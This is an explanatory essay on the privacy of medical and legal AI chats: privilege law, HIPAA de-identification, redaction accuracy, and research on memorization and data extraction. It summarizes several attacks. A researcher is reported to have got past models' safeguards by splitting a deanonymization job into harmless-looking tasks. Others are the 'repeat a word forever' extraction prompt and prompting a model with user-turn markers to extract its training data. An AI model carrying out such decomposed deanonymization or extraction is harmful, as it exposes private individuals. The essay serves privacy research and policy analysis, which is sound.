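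OpenAI wants courts to treat it like a doctor, so it should expect to accept some of a doctor's duties. Its own legal arguments make its case for such a privilege less convincing. It told the public that users' private conversations belong to them. But MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026, facing a privacy suit, OpenAI argued that a user had consented to terms under which it may disclose prompts to third parties. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two other users sued in September over outside reviewers reading chats.

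A narrower privilege would answer many of these objections. It could cover only conversations seeking medical, psychological or legal help, and apply only if the company gives up training on them and routine human review. The user would hold the privilege, so the company could not use it to hide evidence from a customer who sues. Courts would still have to decide which conversations qualify and make exceptions for threats to other people. But users would gain real confidentiality, whereas a privilege without conditions would mainly keep out courts and leave the company free to train.

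### If the nurse sues her employer

Suppose the nurse tells her employer about the pregnancy, loses her job and sues for discrimination and emotional distress. The employer's lawyers ask for everything she has said about her health.

If she used a general chatbot, no professional privilege covers the conversation. The work product rulings don't help her either, because she asked about lithium with no lawsuit in mind. Her lawyer can argue that the request is too broad or irrelevant, and can ask for a protective order. Deleting the chat now could count as destroying evidence. Her training setting doesn't affect whether the court can order her to produce the chat.

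If a patient uses her clinic's AI assistant, HIPAA limits what the clinic and its vendor may do with the conversation, including whether they may train on it. But HIPAA lets the clinic disclose records under a court order, and in some cases in response to a subpoena. Federal courts generally don't recognize a privilege for ordinary conversations with a doctor, though many states do. Courts haven't settled whether a conversation with a clinic's software could count as one with a psychotherapist.

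The nurse has the strongest claim to privilege if she spoke to her psychiatrist with an AI scribe listening, because the *Jaffee* privilege covers psychiatrists. But she can lose the privilege by making her mental health part of the case, and courts disagree about whether an ordinary claim for emotional distress is enough. The order that protected Warner's use of ChatGPT also required her to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor. If the nurse loses the privilege, her employer might learn from a short handwritten note that she discussed medication and pregnancy, while a stored transcript would also contain what she said about her sister.

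## Can a conversation be stripped of what identifies the speaker?

Software can remove most names, phone numbers and addresses from a conversation. It is much worse at removing a combination of ordinary facts that fits only one person, and developers often want the model to learn from those facts. This matters because HIPAA's exemption, vendors' contracts and OpenAI's human review all rely on de-identification.

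### HIPAA's two methods

The US health department, HHS, describes two ways to de-identify health information. An organization can follow a checklist, called Safe Harbor, or have an expert judge the risk.

Safe Harbor lists 18 kinds of identifiers that the organization must remove, whether they concern the patient or the patient's relatives, employer or household.

| Group | Identifiers to remove | What the nurse typed |
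|---|---|---|
| The person | Names; full-face photographs; biometric identifiers such as voiceprints | None |
| Place | Any area smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if they cover more than 20,000 people | A town's population, but not its name |
| Time | Dates more precise than a year, and ages over 89 | None, since "nine weeks pregnant" is a length of time |
| Contact details | Phone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses | None |
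| Numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, license, vehicle and device numbers | None |
| Online traces | Web addresses; IP addresses | None |
| Anything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code | Arguable |

Suppose the nurse had typed her messages into her clinic's assistant, where HIPAA applies. The clinic would have to remove her account number and IP address from the log, but it could probably leave her text unchanged. Only the last row of the table might require a change, and HHS's example of a unique characteristic, the occupation "current President of State University," is far more distinctive than being a pregnant nurse, which describes many thousands of people.

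The organization must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS reads this narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. A clinic would fail the test if it knew that the recipient had a relative in the data and would recognize the case. Having read studies showing that re-identification is possible does not by itself count as actual knowledge.

The alternative, Expert Determination, requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to conclude, and document, that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small." The expert must consider the data both alone and in combination with other information the recipient could reasonably get. HHS sets no number for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to have a particular academic degree.

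A detail is more likely to identify the speaker if it stays the same over time, if few people share it, and if it appears somewhere else next to a name. Birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out more than half of US residents, while birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%. A blood test result may be unique to one patient and still carry little risk, because hardly anyone could look up whose it is.

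An expert who finds the risk too high can delete details, make them vaguer or alter them slightly. In the nurse's case, the expert might delete the size of the town, replace "nurse" with "health worker," or change nine weeks to eleven. Even a two-week change needs care in training data, because the right advice about a drug can depend on the stage of pregnancy.

HHS acknowledges that both methods leave some risk of identification. Some experts put an expiry date on their determinations because technology changes, but the rule does not require one.

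### How software finds identifiers

The simplest redaction tools use patterns and word lists to catch text such as anything shaped like a phone number or any word in a directory of surnames. Other tools use a model trained on notes that people have labeled by hand, which can use the rest of the sentence to distinguish a patient named Rose from the flower. More recent tools give a large language model written instructions for redacting the text.

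More sophisticated tools are not always more accurate. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from another source, while dictionary tools found 97%. People also miss identifiers. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes an experiment in which 14 clinicians marked identifiers in 130 notes. Individual clinicians caught between 63% and 94% of the identifiers.

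People can carefully remove identifying details by hand from a small set of transcripts, but a company with millions of sessions has to rely mostly on software. For *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025), researchers reviewed transcripts of 77 therapy sessions with six people and replaced identifying details with placeholders such as "HUSBAND" and "HOMETOWN."

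Even 97% leaves a lot behind. Suppose a conversation contains 12 identifiers and a tool has a 3% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is:

$$1 - 0.97^{12} \approx 0.31$$

About 31% of such conversations would still contain an identifier. Across a million of them, the tool would miss some 360,000 identifiers in total.

Real misses are correlated. A tool that fails to recognize an unusual surname will probably fail every time the name appears. Fewer conversations therefore contain a miss than if misses were independent, but the misses are concentrated among people whose names the tool handles badly. Some tools limit the damage by replacing each name they find with a realistic fake one, so a reader can't tell which names are real.

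The accuracy figures also depend on correct labels for every identifier in the test data. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers that both the redaction systems and the reference labels had missed. If the labels omit an identifier, a tool that also misses it is not marked wrong.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

The *OpenAI Privacy Filter Model Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a redaction tool small enough to run on a laptop, so a clinic or law firm could mask a text without sending it to anyone.

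The filter reads the whole text and estimates how likely each token is to be at the beginning, middle or end of each kind of identifier, or outside any identifier. A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the tokens, which helps prevent the filter from masking only half of a phone number. Developers can adjust this step to mask more or less text.

The filter covers eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None includes a diagnosis, an occupation, a pregnancy or the size of a town, so the filter would probably leave the nurse's messages untouched. That is partly by design, because OpenAI wanted the filter to keep context that is not strongly tied to a person.

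In the results below, recall is the share of personal information that the filter caught, and precision is the share of what it masked that was labeled personal. F1 combines the two. OpenAI counted tokens, not whole identifiers.

| Test | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark, artificial text in several languages | 98.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| Artificial medical and legal questions | 79.5 | 41.4 | 54.5 |
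| The same questions, after training on 10% of that set's training data | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.2 |

Part of the drop in the middle row comes from the labels. The medical and legal set labels only details about the person asking as personal, so the filter lost precision when it masked details about anyone else. If the nurse had named her sister, masking the name would have counted as an error even though it protected the sister. The set also contains unusual kinds of account numbers, which lowered recall.

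The last row shows how much a tool can improve when it is trained on the kind of text it will process. A developer that skips this training could get much worse results than the headline figure. If a tool caught each of 12 identifiers in a conversation only 79.5% of the time, about 94% of conversations would keep at least one.

OpenAI's other tests show that the filter depends on nearby clues. It caught 92% of phone numbers when the words before them made clear what they were, but 32% of those that appeared alone. It caught only 41% of addresses, even with a clue in front. It also struggled when someone gave an account number a nickname and revealed the number much later, as people may do in a long chat.

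The model card warns against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity. It advises extra caution with medical and legal text and recommends keeping human review for highly sensitive work. Human review is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own use of the filter, which is meant to remove personal details before a human reads the prompt. The model card reports no accuracy figures for real ChatGPT conversations.

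### Why the nurse doesn't need a name

To see why removing names may not be enough, take some invented rates. Suppose 1% of people in her town are nurses, 3% of the nurses are pregnant, and 0.5% of people take lithium. If these facts are independent, the expected number of pregnant nurses on lithium in a town of 8,000 is:

$$8{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 \times 0.005 = 0.012$$

Given that the nurse exists, there is only about a 1% chance that anyone else in town fits the description. The facts are not independent, since some women stop taking lithium before they become pregnant. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, the chance of another match would be about 11%. Including her sister's hospital stay would lower that chance further.

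She did not name the town, however. If a stranger could not tell which of 100 similar towns she lived in, the expected number of other matches would rise to about 1.2. Removing a town's name therefore gives some protection against strangers, but none against a colleague, who already knows where she lives.

A redaction tool can't detect this difference, because it depends on who is reading. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argued more generally that sanitizing text reduces risk to an unknown extent, since software often can't identify what is private from the text alone.

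### Finding a record from three facts

The colleague's position resembles that of the attacker in *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split each record into separate facts, then picked three at random and reworded them to represent what someone might know about a person. A search program looked for the sanitized record that best matched those facts, and a language model judged how much of the original record the attacker could then infer.

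The records were conversations from WildChat and patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions. The search found the right MedQA record 92% of the time in the original text and 79% of the time after Microsoft's Azure redaction tool had processed it. For WildChat, the rate fell from 97% to 82%.

After redaction, the attacker could still infer 74% of the information in the exam questions, compared with about 85% without redaction and 20% from the three facts alone.

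In the attack behind the 74% figure, the attacker starts with a known person, whose record is certain to be in the collection, and learns more about that person. The figure is therefore not the share of patients whose identity the attack revealed. Much of the 74% is also the medical content that makes a record worth keeping. Exam questions rarely include names or addresses, so the Azure tool had little to remove. Still, the WildChat result suggests that redaction does little to stop someone who already knows a few facts and has access to the collection.

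A stronger method used GPT-4o to guess eight attributes, such as age, location and occupation, and then rewrite the text to hide them. After three rounds, the search still found the right exam record 54% of the time, and the attacker could infer 47% of the information. The rewriting also removed useful content. A model answered the exam questions with 69% accuracy using the original descriptions, 62% using the rewritten ones and 44% with no description.

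Rewriting can also lose clinical information, and *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) examined how much is lost when language models de-identify text.

### Finding a name on the web

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the scientists among them, starting with only the text of their interviews.

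Li had a model pick out, from 125 interviews with scientists, the 24 that mentioned published work. A model with web search then looked for publications that fit the work described in each interview, and Li checked its most confident matches by hand. Six interviews matched a specific publication, in some cases a thesis with a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless.

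Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." That may answer the complaint about consent, but the interviewer had told at least one group of participants that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the speakers in the same interviews, and judged that they had correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists who discussed past research. Neither team could confirm every match, so Lermen and colleagues also tested 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a model a summary of each person's posts. The model correctly identified 67% of the users,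 and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In a larger test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their method found 45% of these people, and 99% of the matches it made were correct. An older method that compared lists of attributes found 0.1%.

Speakers are easier to identify when there is more text to work from. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users across two sets of posts by the films they discussed. They matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This is a reason to worry about training methods that combine one user's conversations, as Meta's persona step does.

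*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and found consistent matches for 43, or 3.4%. This rate is a better guide to the risk for an ordinary participant than the figures for scientists with publications, although a stronger model might have found more matches.

Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so they could check the models' answers. The best models identified the person in about 48% of the interviews. Wen and Li then tested several defenses on 143 of the interviews in which at least one model had identified the person.

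| Change to the interview | Characters changed (%) | Average share identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1 |
| Mask names and similar items with Presidio, a Microsoft tool | 0.42 | 62.0 |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 1.50 | 45.9 |
| Remove passages that a model trained on earlier attacks marked as risky | 2.64 | 35.1 |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 0.85 | 34.2 |

The averages cover 12 model configurations, but an attacker can try several. In 85.3% of the interviews masked with Presidio, at least one configuration identified the person. The last two rows are more encouraging, because small changes in the right places can halve the success rate. But false details could teach a medical model something wrong, and Wen and Li did not measure how useful the altered text would be for training.

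Researchers also used Presidio to de-identify real therapy sessions for *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026). They transcribed the sessions on their own system and kept only the de-identified transcripts for analysis. These clients may have told their therapists little that also appears on the web, so the 85.3% figure does not mean that a stranger could identify them.

### Do these results apply to clinical chats?

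None of these experiments attacked a collection of real clinical chats, so their success rates do not measure the risk to a patient. Most of the people in them were unusually easy to find, because scientists publish their work and the Hacker News users had chosen to link their accounts to their real names. In Wen and Li's test, the models confidently and correctly identified an average of 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A nurse probably leaves fewer searchable traces than a professor does. Lermen and colleagues also cite research in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions.

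However, public facts about a speaker can expose a more sensitive one that appears only in the conversation. At the invented rates, the expected number of pregnant nurses in the town is 2.4. If an attacker knew the town, a hospital's staff page and a few pregnancy announcements might narrow the search to two or three people, and a relative's post about the sister might show which of them was the speaker. The attacker would then learn about the lithium from the chat, without having to find it on the web.

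The attacker might also pick the wrong person. Wen and Li found that when the correct name had appeared in the search results but the model chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. Another pregnant nurse in the town could then face questions about a drug she has never taken.

### What de-identification is good for

The best argument for de-identification is that most people who see a training conversation are not trying to find out whose it is. Removing names keeps a contractor who reads a prompt from recognizing a neighbor's name or looking her up on impulse. It also makes a stolen file harder to use for blackmail.

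An attacker trying to identify a speaker needs the text, outside information about the person, and a way to connect the two. The text of Anthropic's interviews and WildChat is public, but companies usually keep their training data private. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes* noted in 2019 that organizations almost never shared de-identified patient data freely, because it was hard to tell how well the data would resist an attack.

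This is a good argument for combining de-identification with strict limits on access, but a weaker one for HIPAA's approach, which lifts its restrictions once the data pass either test. HHS says that an organization may make recipients promise not to re-identify anyone, but the rule does not require it. HHS last reviewed its guidance in February 2025, before Li showed that a re-identification attempt could cost less than 50 cents. Even if access to the text is limited, a model trained on it might still leak information from it.

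### SonderMind's distilled sessions

SonderMind, a US company with a network of therapists, fine-tunes its AI companion, Sonder, on data from real therapy sessions, and tries to remove much more than names from that data. *Toward Clinically Grounded LLMs* (Reed and Clarke, August 27, 2026) describes how the company does this fine-tuning. Reed and Clarke work for SonderMind.

The data go through de-identification, cleaning, obfuscation and pseudonymization, in that order. A final step, distillation, reduces each session to what Reed and Clarke call its therapeutic dynamics: the structure of the exchange, the type of therapy and technique, and the kind of move the therapist makes. They say SonderMind does not train on transcripts and discards the specifics of a person's life before training begins.

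They give no example of the result. If the nurse had talked to a SonderMind therapist about her medication, the distilled session might describe a client who feared a relapse because of a relative's experience, and a therapist who explored the fear before offering information. A colleague would struggle to recognize her from that.

Reed and Clarke warn that a company that removes too little risks leakage from the model, but "strip too much, and there's no signal left to learn." The right balance depends on what the model is supposed to learn. Distillation could preserve a therapist's timing or willingness to disagree. It would be much less useful for teaching a model how to answer a question about lithium in pregnancy, because the answer depends on both the drug and the pregnancy.

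*Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) proposes a related method for psychiatric case descriptions. It turns each description into a map of clinical facts, times and relationships, changes the identifying context, and has a language model write a new text from the altered map. This keeps more clinical detail than SonderMind's approach seems to, so more identifying detail has to be disguised.

SonderMind's account contains very little evidence about privacy. Reed and Clarke say that "memorization checks confirmed the model absorbed no specifics," but they do not describe the checks or give results. They report no attempt to re-identify a client from the distilled sessions, and they do not say whether clients agreed to this use of their therapy. They also say the fine-tuned model behaves more like a human clinician, but they base this mainly on another model's judgment of simulated conversations and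 give no figures.

The company could test the distillation much as Xin and colleagues tested redaction. Under strict access rules, it could give an independent team a set of distilled sessions and three facts about each of several clients, then publish how often the team matched the clients to the right sessions.

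## Do models memorize the conversations they are trained on?

Models memorize parts of their training conversations. The risk is highest when a model learns to write the sensitive text, and much lower when the text only influences a score. A model can also reveal something private without repeating anyone's exact words.

### What counts as memorization

Verbatim extraction means getting a model to output a passage exactly as it appeared in the training data. A stranger might type the first half of the nurse's message and have the model continue with her sister's hospital stay and the town of 8,000, which would reveal her diagnosis in her own words.

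Near-verbatim or semantic memorization preserves the content but changes some of the wording. For example, the model might describe a nurse in a small town who is ten weeks pregnant and afraid to stop her lithium. Her colleague would recognize her from this description, even though a search for exact matches would miss it. Exact reproduction matters more for a phone number, which is useless if one digit is wrong.

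Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the text, so the result often reveals little. But if a company trained a model only on an addiction clinic's sessions, a positive result would show that the person in the text was a patient there. It could also help confirm that a leaked transcript is real.

*Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) proposes judging any such leak by how much the attacker must know beforehand and how sensitive the revealed information is. A model that reveals a patient's HIV status to anyone who knows her name is more dangerous than one that reveals it only to someone who already has half her medical record.

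### Scoring a planted secret

Researchers can measure memorization by planting a random secret, called a canary, in the training data. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a score called exposure for this purpose. The researchers list every value the secret could have had, and rank them by how probable the trained model considers each one:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible secrets}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true secret})$$

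A six-digit number has a million possible values, and $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000)$ is about 19.9. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is 19.9 bits, because $\log_2(1)$ is 0. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 10 bits, and an attacker who tries numbers in ranked order needs a thousand guesses instead of a million. A number that wasn't in the training data would typically rank near the middle and have an exposure of about 1 bit.

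Exposure can detect a secret that the model has partly learned but would not yet output. Even a secret that ranks first may not appear in an answer, since the score compares it only with the other values on the list. The method also requires a list of alternatives, and there is no obvious one for the nurse's account of her sister.

### From web pages to patient records

The early evidence came from models trained on web text. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) credits Carlini and colleagues with first showing that people could recover individual training examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, a team mainly from Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it eventually printed a real chief executive's email signature, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training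 Data*. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The range is wide because the estimates come from different models and extraction methods.

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a more relevant test, using clinical records. The researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 Yale New Haven Health System inpatient records that had not been de-identified, to diagnose disease. They then gave each model the beginning of a training record and checked whether its output repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original.

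A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) produced a match in 2.29% of cases when given a 50-token opening and in 28.17% when given a 500-token opening. Without fine-tuning, the same model's rates were 0% and 7.24%, so some of the matches were probably standard phrases that any model could guess.

The fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifiers across 10,000 outputs. More than two-thirds were dates or ages, and 901 were names, which could include doctors' names as well as patients'. Li and colleagues also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the source records. They found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as substance use and family relationships. De-identifying the records before training would have removed many of the names and dates, but probably not most of those 98 details.

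An attacker with 500 tokens of someone's hospital record already knows a lot about that person. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) started with much less information. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 family-medicine patients. They used continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict every token of a document, not only an answer.

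When the researchers gave the model facts an acquaintance might know, such as a patient's age, occupation and number of children, only 4.8% of the text it wrote matched that patient's notes. When they gave it the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, provider and practice location), 95.9% of outputs contained at least one passage copied from the patient's notes. These outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes.

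The model also revealed diagnoses. Ronaghi and colleagues measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given the appointment details, the model scored 0.91 for abortion, 0.82 for HIV and 0.78 for bipolar disorder. Its average score over six diagnoses was 0.22 higher than for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so age and sex alone do not explain the result.

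If the nurse's records had been in that training set, a ward manager who saw her appointment reminder might have been able to use it to extract her diagnosis from the model. In the test with appointment details, the model was right every time it attributed bipolar disorder to a patient. But about half of the tested patients had the condition, and false positives could be more common in a group where few people have it.

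Harmless templates, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have, made up 36% of the memorized tokens. The researchers also made serious leaks more likely by using identifiable notes, selecting patients with sensitive diagnoses and testing the model before any post-training. Their results show that serious leaks can happen, but a hospital that removed names before training should expect less leakage.

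### The model memorizes what it has to supply

A deployment conversation differs from a medical note because it has two sides. In supervised fine-tuning, developers commonly train the model to predict only the answer. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, write the loss as:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. The sum covers only the answer. The nurse's message is in $x$, so it influences training without the model having to reproduce it.

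Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on banking questions and planted invented customers, each with a four-digit code. The code always appeared in the answer. In some runs it also appeared in the prompt, and in others the researchers redacted it from the prompt. They then hid the code and measured its exposure, which has a maximum of 13.29 bits.

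When the prompt showed the code, the model learned to copy whatever code it saw, and median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 repetitions. When the prompt did not show the code, the model could lower its loss only by memorizing it, and median exposure reached the maximum by 16 repetitions.

This is fairly good news for the nurse. If the chatbot's answer mentions lithium and her pregnancy, the model can learn to copy both from her message instead of memorizing them. She loses that protection if the developer also trains on her side of the conversation. The protection also weakens if a redaction tool masks her account number in her message but misses it in the reply, because the model then has to produce the number from memory. A badly redacted conversation could therefore be riskier than an unredacted one, although nobody has tested this with real chats.

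AI scribes may have the same problem. When a developer trains a model to write a clinician's note from the transcript alone, the note may include facts the clinician added from the patient's chart, which the model cannot copy because the transcript does not contain them.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) examines names that appeared only in the prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. Given the 50 tokens before a patient's or doctor's name, the model produced the right name once, no more often than before fine-tuning. When the researchers also supplied the name's first letter, correct answers rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but covered only 15 different names each time. Putting a name only in the prompt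 lowers the risk of memorization but does not remove it.

### Why a reward carries less text

An example answer gives the model the token that should come next at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to $\log_2(100{,}000)$, or about 16.6 bits, so an answer of 200 tokens can carry up to about 3,300 bits. Real text carries much less because it is predictable. A label that marks one of two answers as better carries at most one bit.

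A reward model may process the nurse's entire conversation and could memorize parts of it. But it passes the chatbot only a score for an answer the chatbot wrote, and the chatbot can't learn her sister's history from that score alone.

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference using artificial computer code. Some examples included invented file paths containing a person's name. The researchers counted an example as memorized only if the trained model nearly reproduced it and a comparison model that had never seen it did not. For the file paths, the table gives the share of outputs that reproduced them.

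| Where the model met the examples | Ordinary code memorized (%) | File paths with names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6 | 50 |
| A reward model, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.9 | 0 |
| Direct preference training | 18.2 to 19.5 | 0.6 |

The last row is for IPO, a close relative of DPO. Like DPO, it trains the model directly on the text of both answers. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that DPO also fits its preference data more closely than PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

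The file paths fit this pattern less well, since IPO reproduced very few of them. The IPO tests also used different models from the other two rows, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a developer with sensitive preference pairs has a reason to prefer a separate reward model to DPO. This applies to Meta's persona method, which uses DPO.

Despite the low figure for reward models, a prompt can still be memorized if the developer also uses it in other training. Pappu and colleagues found that between 43% and 47% of the ordinary examples memorized in fine-tuning were still memorized after reinforcement learning on other data. If a company fine-tunes on the nurse's conversation and then uses her prompt for reinforcement learning, the model can memorize the prompt during fine-tuning, even though it would not have done so from reinforcement learning alone.

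Reinforcement learning alone can also cause a model to memorize some prompts. In the same experiments, the model memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts after 70 passes through them.

### Getting post-training data back out

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler attack. A chatbot's training conversations contain markers that show who is speaking. The researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, let it continue, and compared what it wrote with its published training data. They needed no information about any particular training example.

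Barbero and colleagues used OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to generate a million texts this way. They compared meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when two texts mean similar things. In one case, the model reproduced a math problem and its solution but changed some of the multiple-choice options. The embedding score was 0.986 out of 1, but a character-by-character comparison gave 0.699, below the usual cutoff of 0.9 for near-verbatim memorization. They estimate that character matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they could extract.

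This suggests that a company searching only for exact matches could greatly underestimate how much a model leaks from medical conversations. But math problems often resemble one another, so a close match in meaning does not prove that the model learned from that particular example. Likewise, a close match to a conversation about headaches would be weak evidence of a leak, while a match that included the nurse's whole situation would be much stronger evidence.

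The researchers also extracted some questions word for word from a model trained by reinforcement learning. The probability of many training questions rose during this training, in some cases from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, and Barbero and colleagues could not explain why. The model may have memorized the extracted questions earlier, but that would not account for the rise. Their attack doesn't work directly on a closed chatbot such as ChatGPT, because the company inserts the markers itself.

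Two later studies agree that reinforcement learning leaves weaker traces. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) mixed 64 known math problems into 640 training prompts. The trained model did better on those problems than on similar ones it had not seen, but tests based on the probability of the text found little sign of them because the reward did not depend on the reference answer's wording. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) adds that such tests fail because the model learns from its own outputs. It looks instead for reasoning that has become less varied. Both studies used problems with checkable answers, and a reward model trained on patients' reactions might behave differently.

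### What raises the risk

Repetition usually increases memorization. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' email experiments, a small model's median exposure was about 4 bits after a secret had appeared eight times, and after 16 appearances the model often output the secret exactly. Clinicians repeat information when they copy old notes into new ones. Chatbot users repeat it when they explain their circumstances again in every new chat, so the nurse could appear in the data 20 times without sending the same message twice.

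But Szep and colleagues found that how often a name appeared in the training data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training step much larger. The header was irrelevant to the task, so learning it would have done little to improve the model's performance.

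Rare details are risky because a model can't work them out from general patterns. It can learn to predict "take with food" from thousands of similar conversations, but to predict a random code or an unusual family history, it has to store it. Leakage is also uneven. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) found that verbatim extraction affected a small fraction of documents, so average leakage can be low even if a few people's records are easy to extract.

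Larger models generally memorize more. Maricato found that leakage of identifiers in ordinary prose rose from 4.0% to 12.1% as models grew from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Li and colleagues saw medical models copy from clinical guidelines in 10.48% of tests at 7 billion parameters and 21.78% at 70 billion. Fine-tuning has a less regular effect. Szep and colleagues found that it did not consistently increase leakage in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

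More passes through the training data also raise the risk of memorization, and stopping when the model performs best does not prevent it. In the Yale experiment, copying had increased substantially by the third or fourth pass, but diagnostic accuracy did not peak until the seventh. Three passes after that peak, the copying rate had risen from 7.53% to 11.61% and the diagnoses were less accurate.

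Whether a test with planted secrets finds memorization can depend on when each secret appears in training and how often the others appear. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that secrets appearing late had higher exposure when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was constant. When the rate shrank toward the end of training, secrets appearing early had higher exposure. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every code appeared four times, but reached the maximum when some of the others appeared more often. A company that plants a few secrets and finds no leak has tested only one such arrangement, which is a reason to want more detail about SonderMind's memorization checks.

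### Can someone tell that a conversation was used?

Membership inference has mostly failed on models trained once through a huge collection of text. *CheckMIABench* (2026) removed the clues that made earlier tests too easy, and found that no attack did significantly better than chance on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) gave the attacker many comparison models, which few real attackers could afford to train. Even so, the attack's score, for which 0.5 is chance, stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

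Fine-tuned models are easier targets because they are often trained several times on a smaller set of examples. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports a score of 0.774 for a model with 70 billion parameters fine-tuned on artificial clinical notes. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tests a method that looks at tokens the fine-tuned model fails to predict but still gives a higher probability than the original model did. The method detected 14.0% of training texts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other texts. The earlier method used for comparison detected 1.8% of training texts.

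The method's usefulness depends on what the attacker already suspects. If 100 out of 100,000 candidate conversations were in the training data, the method would correctly flag about 14 and wrongly flag about 100. If half of 10,000 candidates were in it, the method would correctly flag about 700 and wrongly flag about 5. An employer with one suspicious transcript would learn little from a negative result, but a positive one could be strong evidence if the employer had good reason to think the transcript was real.

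The same method could help users. If the nurse had opted out and kept a copy of her chat, a reliable version could show whether the company had trained on it anyway. With a detection rate of 14%, though, the current method would miss most violations.

### Has a released chatbot repeated a user's conversation?

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case in which a released language model memorized one user's training conversation and revealed it to another.

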